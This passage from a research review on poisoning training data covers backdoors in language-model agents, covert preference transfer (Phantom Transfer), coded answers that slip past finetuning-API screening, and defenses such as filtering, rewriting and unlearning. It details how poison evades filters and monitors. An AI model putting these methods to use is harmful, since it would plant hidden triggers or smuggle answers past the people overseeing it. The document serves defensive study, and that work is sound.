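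A developer can also rewrite pages instead of removing them. Some developers already use a language model to paraphrase web text and improve its quality, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. After paraphrasing, only 1.2% of the documents with a gibberish backdoor still contained it. This is equivalent to a filter with 98.8% recall, and would leave the backdoor in about 120 of 10,000 poisoned documents. For poison that unlocks harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents. But when the poison was a fluent claim that one company's products were better than another's, the claim survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve a text's claims, so it can't be expected to remove this kind of poison.

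Graf and colleagues also suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, or leaving them out. Like an integrity hash, dropping all comments would work no matter how well the attacker wrote. But it would also discard honest comments, including useful answers on discussion sites, and would leave poison in the main text of a page.

### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, on data they usually choose carefully and keep private. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and starts a program of the attacker's choice.

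Models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through three stages of post-training on clean data. It first imitated good examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practiced tasks that a program could check.

The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. The poison also came in two styles. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. Declarations were documents in ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger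 and command as fact.

With declarations, the agents had these success rates at the end of post-training. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if the agent produced the command at least once.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

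Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the rates look high, since an agent that runs the command in only about 8% of single attempts could still score 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The comparison between triggers is also somewhat uneven. The file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in background text attached to an unrelated task, so the agent had to abandon that task to run the command.

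Clean post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate was low right after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. A developer who tested a downloaded base model in that format could therefore miss the backdoor even with the right trigger. Standard benchmarks wouldn't reveal it either, since the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

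Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0% with the rare string in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding in conversation, which clean conversations then overwrite. Declarations teach something more like a fact, which nothing in post-training contradicts. Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they are ordinary prose and lack the recognizable layout of sample conversations.

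### Model size, number and share

Attack success rose with model size in these experiments, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That is plausible, since backdoors added by fine-tuning in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments also persisted more in larger models. But Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained 0.1% poison favoring one company over a competitor. Before post-training, the poison raised the models' preference for the favored company by about 19 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

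The two studies differ too much to contradict each other directly. Graf and colleagues measured a mild preference that needed no trigger, and fine-tuning on balanced, helpful answers may correct such a preference. Clean data contain no examples with a secret trigger, so they can't correct a backdoor in the same way. The variety of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts, by a rough calculation more than 20,000 times each in their largest training set, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in dozens of styles. A larger model might memorize repeated text without applying it to other situations, though neither study tested this.

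The agent experiments also don't show whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant about 500,000 documents. The results show that larger models learn or retain more from the same poison, but not what would happen if a developer added ten times as much clean text, as developers of larger models usually do.

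Hu and colleagues also tried less poison, using the rare-string trigger and a single run of the largest model at each level.

| Share of tokens poisoned | Approximate number of documents | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

These runs changed the number and the share of poisoned documents together, so their effects can't be separated. For a commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker who needed 0.0005% of the dataset would have to place 250,000 documents of this length, while one who needed a fixed number might succeed with 2,500. Separating the effects would require keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed and varying the amount of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for an attack that makes a model produce gibberish.

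The smallest of these budgets contained about 500,000 tokens of poison, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced a backdoor for Souly and colleagues. Yet with this budget, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. Running a command in the middle of another task may be harder to learn than producing gibberish, or post-training may have removed most of the effect. Either way, Souly and colleagues' result doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor an attacker might want.

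### Defending the data or the deployed agent

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, but their own figures suggest that a less capable filter could still be useful. A filter that removed a random 90% of the poison would have reduced 500,000 documents to 50,000, which in the runs above meant a fall from 20.0% to 0.8%. Reaching the lowest level they tested would have required 99.5% recall and brought no visible further benefit. These are single runs with the weaker trigger, and the team did not try smaller amounts of poison with the file-path trigger, which had been almost nine times as successful. But 0.1% of all tokens is also far more poison than an attacker would have placed even by poisoning every page with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample.

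Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to guard the agent's actions. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command to do harm. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated part of the computer, give it only the permissions it needs, restrict it to approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. A program that checks each command before it runs can work without recognizing the trigger, which helps when the trigger is an ordinary file path that users can't avoid typing.

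These safeguards suit the backdoor in the experiments because it always issues nearly the same conspicuous command. Hu and colleagues note that an agent might instead write code with a subtle weakness adapted to each project, but leave open whether pretraining poison could teach this. Checking commands also wouldn't stop a model that has learned to favor one company's products, since it can do this by answering a question, without issuing a command.

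## Instruction-tuning data in which no single sample looks wrong

Instruction-tuning datasets, which teach a language model to answer requests, are far smaller than pretraining datasets. Alpaca, a widely used public instruction-tuning dataset, has 52,000 prompts with answers. A developer can afford to have another language model read every sample in a dataset that size, which would be very expensive for hundreds of millions of web pages. These checks catch poison that contains something odd, but they have mostly missed a newer kind made of ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

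### Filters that catch a planted word

A word-frequency filter looks for words that are suspiciously common. If $f(w, D)$ is the share of all the words in dataset $D$ that are $w$, the filter compares the suspect data with a reference dataset:

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D_{\text{suspect}})}{f(w, D_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda/|D_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

The small $\lambda$ term prevents division by zero. The filter removes every sample that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a cutoff. A made-up trigger almost never occurs in the reference data, so its ratio is very large.

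A language-model judge can also take into account what a sample means. It first reads about a thousand samples and describes any suspicious themes, then goes through the whole dataset and flags the samples that match them.

*Phantom Transfer* tested both filters on a published backdoor dataset with the trigger "BadMagick", and each caught all of the poison. The word filter removed no clean samples, and the judge removed 6% of them, which contained harmful material unrelated to the backdoor. But the word filter needs the poison to contain an unusual word. It found none of the poison in a dataset about Israeli dishes, while a judge given a description of that attack found all of it.

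### Rewriting every sample

A developer can also rewrite every sample and train on the new versions. For each training sample, the method in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) retrieves the three most similar samples from a trusted, harmless collection. It gives these to the rewriting model as examples to follow, along with an instruction to remove any malicious content.

They tested five backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. Three used a single fixed trigger, such as the phrase "Current year: 2024". The fourth chose among several triggers at random, and the fifth used several at once. Each training set had 400 poisoned and 400 clean samples. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five backdoors.

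| Model | No defense | Plain paraphrase | Safety rewriting without examples | Safety rewriting with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5% | 50.3% | 45.9% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1% | 37.7% | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Average | 74.6% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 30.7% |

One complete run, from preparing the data to testing the model, took 6.5 minutes with example-based rewriting, up from 4.7 minutes. The rewriting left average scores on seven standard benchmarks unchanged or slightly better.

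An attack success rate of 30.7% is still high, but the poison may not account for all of it, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without poison. Halloran and Bhatt counted every triggered request that the model did not refuse as a success, and they give no figure for models fine-tuned on clean data.

The examples mattered more when the poison had no trigger and taught the model to comply with harmful requests. When 2% of 5,000 samples were poisoned this way, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. The score was 73.3% after plain paraphrasing and 33.4% after rewriting with examples.

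Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that examples always help. They treat the rewriter as being in either a benign state $B$ or a malicious state $M$. If $c^-$ is the rewriter's input without the examples $b_1,\dots,b_k$ and $c^+$ is the input with them, then by Bayes' theorem

$$\frac{p(B \mid c^+)}{p(M \mid c^+)} = \frac{p(b_1,\dots,b_k \mid B)}{p(b_1,\dots,b_k \mid M)} \cdot \frac{p(B \mid c^-)}{p(M \mid c^-)}.$$

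If the odds of a benign state are 3 to 1 without examples and the first factor is 2, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability rises from 75% to 86%. But the proof assumes that the first factor is greater than 1, which is nearly the same as assuming that harmless examples make the rewriter safer, and it doesn't show how much safer.

The method depends on poisoned samples containing harmful content that a rewriter can remove, so it has nothing to remove from a sample that is already harmless. Halloran and Bhatt report no test against an attacker who knew the developer would rewrite the data.

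### Scoring each sample by its gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each sample would change the model. They compute the sample's gradient for the last weight matrix, which turns the model's internal representation into a score for every possible next token. The gradient is itself a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The filter takes the 16 strongest and computes

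$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score $\bar H$ is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score high because they teach both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. When the scores form two peaks, the filter puts its cutoff at the low point between them.

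They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, using four backdoors on each. One backdoor had no fixed trigger word but rewrote the whole prompt in the style of the Bible. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the filter caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and backdoor, and attack success rates, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, fell to zero. Recall averaged 100% at every poison level from 1% to 90%. When the data contained no poison, the filter discarded 10.6% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the others.

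These are excellent results, but every attack taught the model to add the same conspicuous sentence, which told the user to click a malicious link. The filter may have reacted mostly to that sentence. Zhao and colleagues note that the gradient $G$ is a sum over the sample's $n$ tokens,

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - e_i)\, u_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ is the representation at position $i$, $q_i$ the predicted probabilities and $e_i$ a vector that marks the correct token. Each token adds at most one direction. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in this kind of training, an answer of three tokens has at most three directions and a low score. Adding a sentence about a link makes the answer longer and raises the score, with or without a trigger. The clean answers in these datasets are mostly short facts, so the filter may partly be measuring length. A dataset with long clean answers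 would show whether it does.

Zhao and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. The attacker, who knew how the filter worked, added harmless sentences to the prompt and put half or more of the correct answer before the link. The filter's recall stayed at 100%, but this attacker kept the sentence that probably made the poison detectable. A stronger attacker would search directly for poison with a low score. They leave that test for later work and limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

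### What a check of one sample cannot see

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without seeing its parameters. A customer might train away the model's safeguards, so the company screens the training samples and the tuned model's answers. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that such screening has a built-in limit if it judges each sample separately. Their attacks use only harmless samples, which an attacker can collect from the model itself before fine-tuning.

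Many requests have several equally good answers, and the attacks exploit this. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a flower, and four flowers are equally likely replies. An attacker can let each flower stand for one option in a multiple-choice question that appears earlier in the prompt, so the choice of flower carries two bits of information. After training on enough of these samples, the model answers dangerous questions in the same code, and anyone screening its output sees only the names of flowers.

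A company that does not know the code cannot tell from one sample whether the model picked the flower at random or to convey an answer, because both would produce each flower a quarter of the time. Even if the company knows the code, a quarter of the clean samples with such prompts will match it by chance, so rejecting every match would remove those along with all the poison. The difference is obvious only over many samples, since about 250 of 1,000 clean samples would match the code, compared with all 1,000 poisoned ones.

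*Phantom Transfer* rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave a judge the code. For each attack, the judge caught all 1,035 coded samples and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. This does not refute Davies and colleagues, because the clean samples were plain multiple-choice questions and the coded ones had an unusual layout. A harder test would have used honest answers to the same unusual prompts as the clean samples.

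### Preferences in unrelated text

The flower code needs an attacker who decides what each answer means. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect that occurs without anyone designing a code. For example, a teacher model that favors owls writes strings of random numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to favor owls too.

Subliminal learning had a serious limitation as a way to poison data. According to *Phantom Transfer*, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers trained Qwen, a model from Alibaba, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The teacher and student seemed to need to start from the same parameters, which would make sense if the numbers reflected quirks that only a copy of the teacher's network would share. An attacker would then need to know which model the victim planned to train and have access to a copy of it.

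### The Phantom Transfer attack

Phantom Transfer replaces the random numbers with answers to Alpaca's prompts. The teacher model writes the answers under a hidden instruction to favor a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and to be as brief as possible. The attacker then removes every answer that mentions the target or that a judge model rates as even slightly favorable to it. The remaining answers are short and look ordinary. One of them explains an API, an interface between programs, as "A software intermediary." The dataset does teach a model to be brief, and a developer would assume that was its purpose.

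The main experiments used four targets: the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. The student models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3-12B, and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each student roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite country" and counted how often it named the target.

When Gemma-3 was the teacher, the students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% after training on clean, equally brief answers. The preference therefore passed between models from different companies, unlike in subliminal learning. It also passed to three more students, though very unevenly. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named them in 6% and 38%.

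The attack's strength was hard to predict. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the average fell to 37%, and the pro-Stalin data had almost no effect on any student. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 does not comply with an instruction to admire Stalin. They also tried 30 public figures as targets for Gemma-3 models of three sizes. In the largest (27 billion parameters), mentions of Neil Armstrong rose by 54 percentage points, while mentions of Pablo Picasso did not rise at all. Mentions rose by at least 10 points for 11 of the 30 figures in this model and for 6 in each of the smaller two, so an attacker with one particular target in mind might well fail.

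The attack can change more than a model's favorites. Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of its answers after training on 5,000 poisoned samples designed to produce that claim, compared with 16% after training on clean ones.

### Eleven defenses

The researchers tested eleven defenses on the data, including a control that removed a random 10% of the samples. They ran six of the defenses on all four students and all four targets, with Gemma-3 as the teacher. The oracle word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the oracle judge had a full description of the attack and its target.

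| Defense | Poisoned samples removed | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Oracle word-frequency filter | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Oracle judge | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | None (all rewritten) | 36% |

Every filter caught less than 6% of the poison. The ordinary judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a higher share than it flagged in any poisoned dataset.

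Paraphrasing was the most effective of the six defenses, but the attack still succeeded 36% of the time, far above the clean baseline. Paraphrasing clearly removes some clues. For example, when a teacher with a pro-British instruction listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party, the paraphrase changed this to "trash bags". Enough of the preference evidently survives such changes for the attack to keep working. Each figure for a single student and target comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so differences of 10 points between individual results mean little, but the averages are more reliable.

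The researchers tried the other five defenses on GPT-4.1 Mini only.

| Target | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

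An isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE normally use representations from a network trained on the poisoned data. Here they used representations from a separate, general-purpose sentence model, so the test gives little evidence of how they would perform in their usual form.

The oracle classifier was a language model trained on actual poison for all four targets, examples that no real defender would have. It stopped the attack only for Stalin. In a separate test, pro-Stalin samples were also the easiest for it to recognize. Having less data after filtering cannot explain why the attack failed for Stalin, since 9,346 pro-Stalin samples remained. Only 4,266 pro-British samples remained, and the attack using them still had a 36% success rate.

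### How much the failures prove

In these tests, every sample was poisoned. A filter that removes 90% of such a dataset leaves one that is still entirely poisoned. In general, if a share $\epsilon$ of the samples is poisoned and a filter with recall $r$ removes no clean ones, the share afterward is

$$\epsilon' = \frac{(1-r)\,\epsilon}{1-r\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon = 1$, this share stays at 100% for any recall below 100%. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, a filter with 90% recall would reduce it to 9%. The low recall is therefore much stronger evidence against the filters than the attack's success after filtering, which no ordinary filter could have changed much.

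The recall figures favor the attacker in one respect, because the attacker had cleaned the data with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the defender used as a judge. A defender with a different or stronger judge might catch more. But real attackers can also run a likely filter in advance and discard whatever it flags, so the test was realistic for any developer who relies on a well-known judge.

A second version of the attack used data that was only half poisoned and made the students favor Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. This backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much worse.

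The samples looked harmless to the researchers, who did not test human reviewers. A person who read several hundred answers in a row might notice a British turn of phrase that is unremarkable in any one of them. A program could also combine evidence across samples. The oracle classifier picked the correct category out of five only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too unreliable to judge single samples but may be enough to judge a whole dataset. Suppose a classifier labels 15% of clean samples pro-Reagan and 30% of a supplier's samples. With 1,000 samples, chance would usually move either figure by no more than three points, so the developer would have good reason to reject the entire delivery. The experiments used the classifier only to remove individual samples. To judge whole datasets this way, a developer would still have to guess the target and obtain examples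 of such poison.

Poisoning also lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so routine testing might reveal it. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean answers from Gemma-3, but between 23% and 36% after training on poisoned ones. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the drop was smaller, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. However, a developer would not have the clean version for comparison and might blame the low score on training the model to be brief. Audits after training often detected something wrong with the openly biased models but did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

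An attacker who poisons a whole dataset is probably its supplier or controls the model that wrote the answers, since a stranger posting comments on websites could not do this. The developer can therefore investigate the supplier, ask which model wrote the data and under what instructions, and refuse data without such records. The developer could also keep the prompts, discard the answers and have a trusted model write new ones. This takes about as much compute as paraphrasing and removes all of the teacher's wording, but the experiments did not test it. It would protect less well against the backdoor version, in which the attacker also rewrote the prompts.

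### Why the share matters here

*Phantom Transfer* also varied how much of the data was poisoned. With Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the student, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. The paper contrasts this with the trigger backdoors of Souly and colleagues, which needed a near-constant number of poisoned samples regardless of the amount of clean data.

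Neither study explains the difference, but a simple model suggests a reason. Let $s$ describe how strongly a model favors the target in ordinary answers. Each of $M$ poisoned samples pulls $s$ toward some value $a$, and each of the $N-M$ clean samples pulls it back toward zero. With a squared loss, training minimizes

$$M(s-a)^2 + (N-M)s^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad s = \frac{M}{N}\,a.$$

Only the share matters. Now let $t$ describe the model's response to a made-up trigger. Clean samples never contain the trigger, so they do not affect $t$. If each poisoned sample closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap to the attacker's value $b$, then

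$$t = b\,\big(1-(1-\eta)^M\big),$$

and the size of the dataset does not appear at all.

This explanation simplifies real training, where samples share parameters and clean data can slowly erase a backdoor. But it also fits the finding that clean fine-tuning weakened Graf and colleagues' brand preference much more than Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor. The version of Phantom Transfer with Reagan as a trigger would be a good test. If the explanation is right, that version's success should depend more on the number of poisoned samples than the ordinary version's does. The researchers tried it only with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean samples.

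When an attack depends on the share of poison in the training data, a developer can weaken it by mixing in trusted data. Adding an equal amount of trusted data halves the share of poison. This would do little against a made-up trigger, and it requires a large supply of data that the developer has reason to trust.

### Competing accounts of the mechanism

Nobody has established how an answer about party supplies or programming can carry a preference for a religion. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that models learn similar associations during pretraining because they train on much of the same text. Certain habits of wording and emphasis might be linked with Catholicism in nearly every model, so a student would pick up the association whichever model the teacher was. This would explain why the preference passes between model families and survives paraphrasing. It also fits the finding that answers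 to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story, carried the preference much better than answers to prompts with few reasonable responses, since open-ended prompts give the teacher more room to vary its wording. Training on five thousand poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts made the student name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

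In an earlier explanation of subliminal learning, Zur and colleagues (2025) also relied on associations between words in the data and the target, but they traced these associations to the starting parameters that teacher and student share. This cannot fully explain Phantom Transfer, although a shared model may still strengthen the effect. When GPT-4.1 wrote the data, a GPT-4.1 student named the target 70% of the time on average, and the other three students did so between 14% and 35% of the time. But when Gemma-3 wrote the data, the Gemma-3 student was no more affected than the two OpenAI students.

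Blank and colleagues argued in 2026 that subliminal learning is the transfer of a steering vector. This is a direction in a model's internal representation that changes its behavior when someone adds it during use. The *Phantom Transfer* team tested a related idea by computing such a vector from 500 prompts,

$$v = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\big(h_i^{\text{biased}} - h_i^{\text{neutral}}\big),$$

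where $h_i$ is the middle-layer representation for prompt $i$ with or without the instruction to favor the target. They added $v$ to a teacher while it wrote answers, then trained students on the result. The answers praised the target openly, and the researchers removed none of them, yet the students rarely adopted the preference. In most settings, they named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time.

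The researchers call this result confusing, because open praise should be easier to learn from than hints. It is evidence against the idea that any text written under a steering vector will pass on the preference, but it does not refute Blank and colleagues, who studied different settings. A weaker teacher may also partly explain the result, since the steered teacher had 4 billion parameters and the main experiments used a model with 12 billion.

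Aden-Ali and colleagues, also in 2026, proposed a more general mechanism based on log-linearity, in which the logarithms of a model's output probabilities behave almost linearly. These explanations suggest different defenses. If the preference depends on a shared starting point, a developer could avoid training a model on text from a copy of itself. But if it depends on associations that most models share, using a different student model would not help, and the developer would need to identify the features of the text that carry the preference. The Phantom Transfer experiments did not identify those features.

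## Removing poison after training

The filters tested on Phantom Transfer missed almost all of the poison, so a developer might not discover poisoned data until after training on it. The developer would then want to remove the poison's effect from a model that may have been very expensive to build, while keeping everything else the model has learned.

### Retraining from scratch

The surest remedy is to delete the poisoned samples and train a new model on the rest, because the new model can't learn from data it wasn't trained on. Researchers therefore judge repairs that require less computation by how closely the repaired model matches a retrained one. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time on the retrained model and 30% of the time on the repaired one, the repair has left much of the poison's effect in place.

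*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that a model that has "unlearned" some samples through a shortcut can remain distinguishable from a retrained one when test inputs are slightly altered, even when all the data are clean. A small difference between the two models therefore doesn't always come from poison.

Retraining takes about as much time and compute as the original training. This may be trivial for a developer who only fine-tunes. In tests by Halloran and Bhatt, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took less than five minutes, so a developer could go back to the downloaded model and start again. Repeating a large pretraining run takes far more of both, which is the main reason to look for less demanding repairs.

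An attacker can also make removal take more computation. Some methods for deleting a user's data make small corrections to the model and retrain it only when the estimated error of these corrections passes a limit. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed poison that increases this error, so the company has to retrain more often.

Retraining works only if the developer has found the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data will put the trigger into the new model too. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer found 750 of them. The remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed to install their gibberish backdoor at every model size they tested.

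Retraining can even activate an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds two sets of samples to the training data, one harmful and one that cancels the harm, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the company that trained the model to delete the canceling samples, perhaps under a privacy law. When the company removes them and retrains, the harmful samples take effect.

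### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method that searches for small changes with a large effect, can repair a model as well as inspect it. The developer needs the model's parameters and some clean images but none of the poisoned ones. For each class $t$, the search looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\; t\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

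The first term is low when the pattern makes the model assign clean images to class $t$. The second keeps the mask small. The developer then compares the masks. If nine classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 8, the tenth probably has a backdoor. To remove it, the developer pastes the reconstructed pattern onto clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, which teaches it to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

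A search for the planted pattern can find the wrong one. Even a clean network has patterns that push almost any image toward one class, and Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse easily gets stuck on one of these. Their detector avoids the problem because a repaired copy of the network still reacts to the accidental patterns but no longer strongly to the planted one.

In tests of Neural Cleanse, detection and repair often didn't succeed together. On larger models, the defense detected backdoors but often couldn't reconstruct the trigger exactly enough to repair the model. On smaller models, it often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, it reconstructed the trigger accurately.

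Trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger is one small pattern that works on every image. Large triggers and triggers that change with each input violate this assumption, and a targeted attack such as Witches' Brew has no trigger to reconstruct.

Triggers are harder to find in text than in images because words can't be adjusted gradually. GPT-2, an older language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 127 trillion possible three-token triggers. The developer would also have to guess what the trigger does, since a language model has no short list of classes to try in turn.

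### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning (2018) doesn't require the developer to know the trigger or even to be sure that there is one. It assumes that some parts of the network respond to the trigger and do little else. The developer:

1. runs clean images through the network and records how active each channel, a group of related neurons, is in a late layer;
2. removes the least active channels, stopping before accuracy on clean images falls too far;
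3. fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

Fine-tuning alone could leave the backdoor untouched. If a weight $w$ carries the activation $a$ of one neuron to the next layer's input $z$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = a\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}.$$

A neuron that responds only to the trigger has activation $a = 0$ on every clean image, so training on clean images never changes its weight $w$. Pruning removes such neurons. Fine-tuning then repairs the damage from pruning and changes neurons that serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Weight decay, another repair that Lukas and Kerschbaum tested, shrinks large weights whether or not they affect the output on clean images.

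Pruning relies on poison using neurons that are inactive on clean data, so it can fail when the poison uses ordinary features. If the trigger is a hat and many clean photographs contain hats, the neurons that detect hats will be active on clean data and pruning won't remove them. The same should hold for clean-label targeted attacks, which make the network classify one parrot as a dog through the features it uses to recognize real dogs.

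Lukas and Kerschbaum try to repair these shared neurons. They keep a frozen copy of the suspect model and train the original to make its internal representation as different as possible from the copy's, while keeping its answers on trusted images correct. This changes much of what the trusted images don't require, possibly including the backdoor. They also tested CLIP and concluded that backdoors in large models trained on large datasets are easier to detect but harder to remove.

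### Unlearning samples known to be poisoned

A developer who has found the poisoned samples can try to cancel their effect directly. Machine unlearning began as a way to delete people's data from trained models, and researchers later applied it to poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, each with a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the original training compute.

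| Method | How it changes the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the remaining clean data |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise added to each step |
| CFk | Continues training only the last few layers |
| EUk | Resets the last few layers and trains them again on clean data |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisoned samples |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the poison while lowering it on clean data |
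| SCRUB | Keeps answers close to the old model's on clean data and pushes them away on the poison |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter much more for the poison than for other data |

They tested the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge IMDB reviews. The image attacks were Witches' Brew, which targets single photographs, and Gradient Canceling, which lowers overall accuracy. For the reviews, they used a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney" and changed the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word.

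The team also invented a tracer, which it calls Gaussian poisoning. It adds random noise $\xi$ to some training samples and keeps a record of the noise. This hardly affects accuracy but leaves a trace in the model. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image, and $\varepsilon$ the noise's standard deviation, an auditor computes

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

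For a model that never saw the noise, $I$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A shift in the mean shows that some of the noise's influence remains.

### What the eight methods left behind

None of the methods matched retraining across all the attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the Gradient Canceling attack. Each method that trains on the data made ten passes through it.

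| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Retrained without poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Gradient descent | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| CFk | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| EUk | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |

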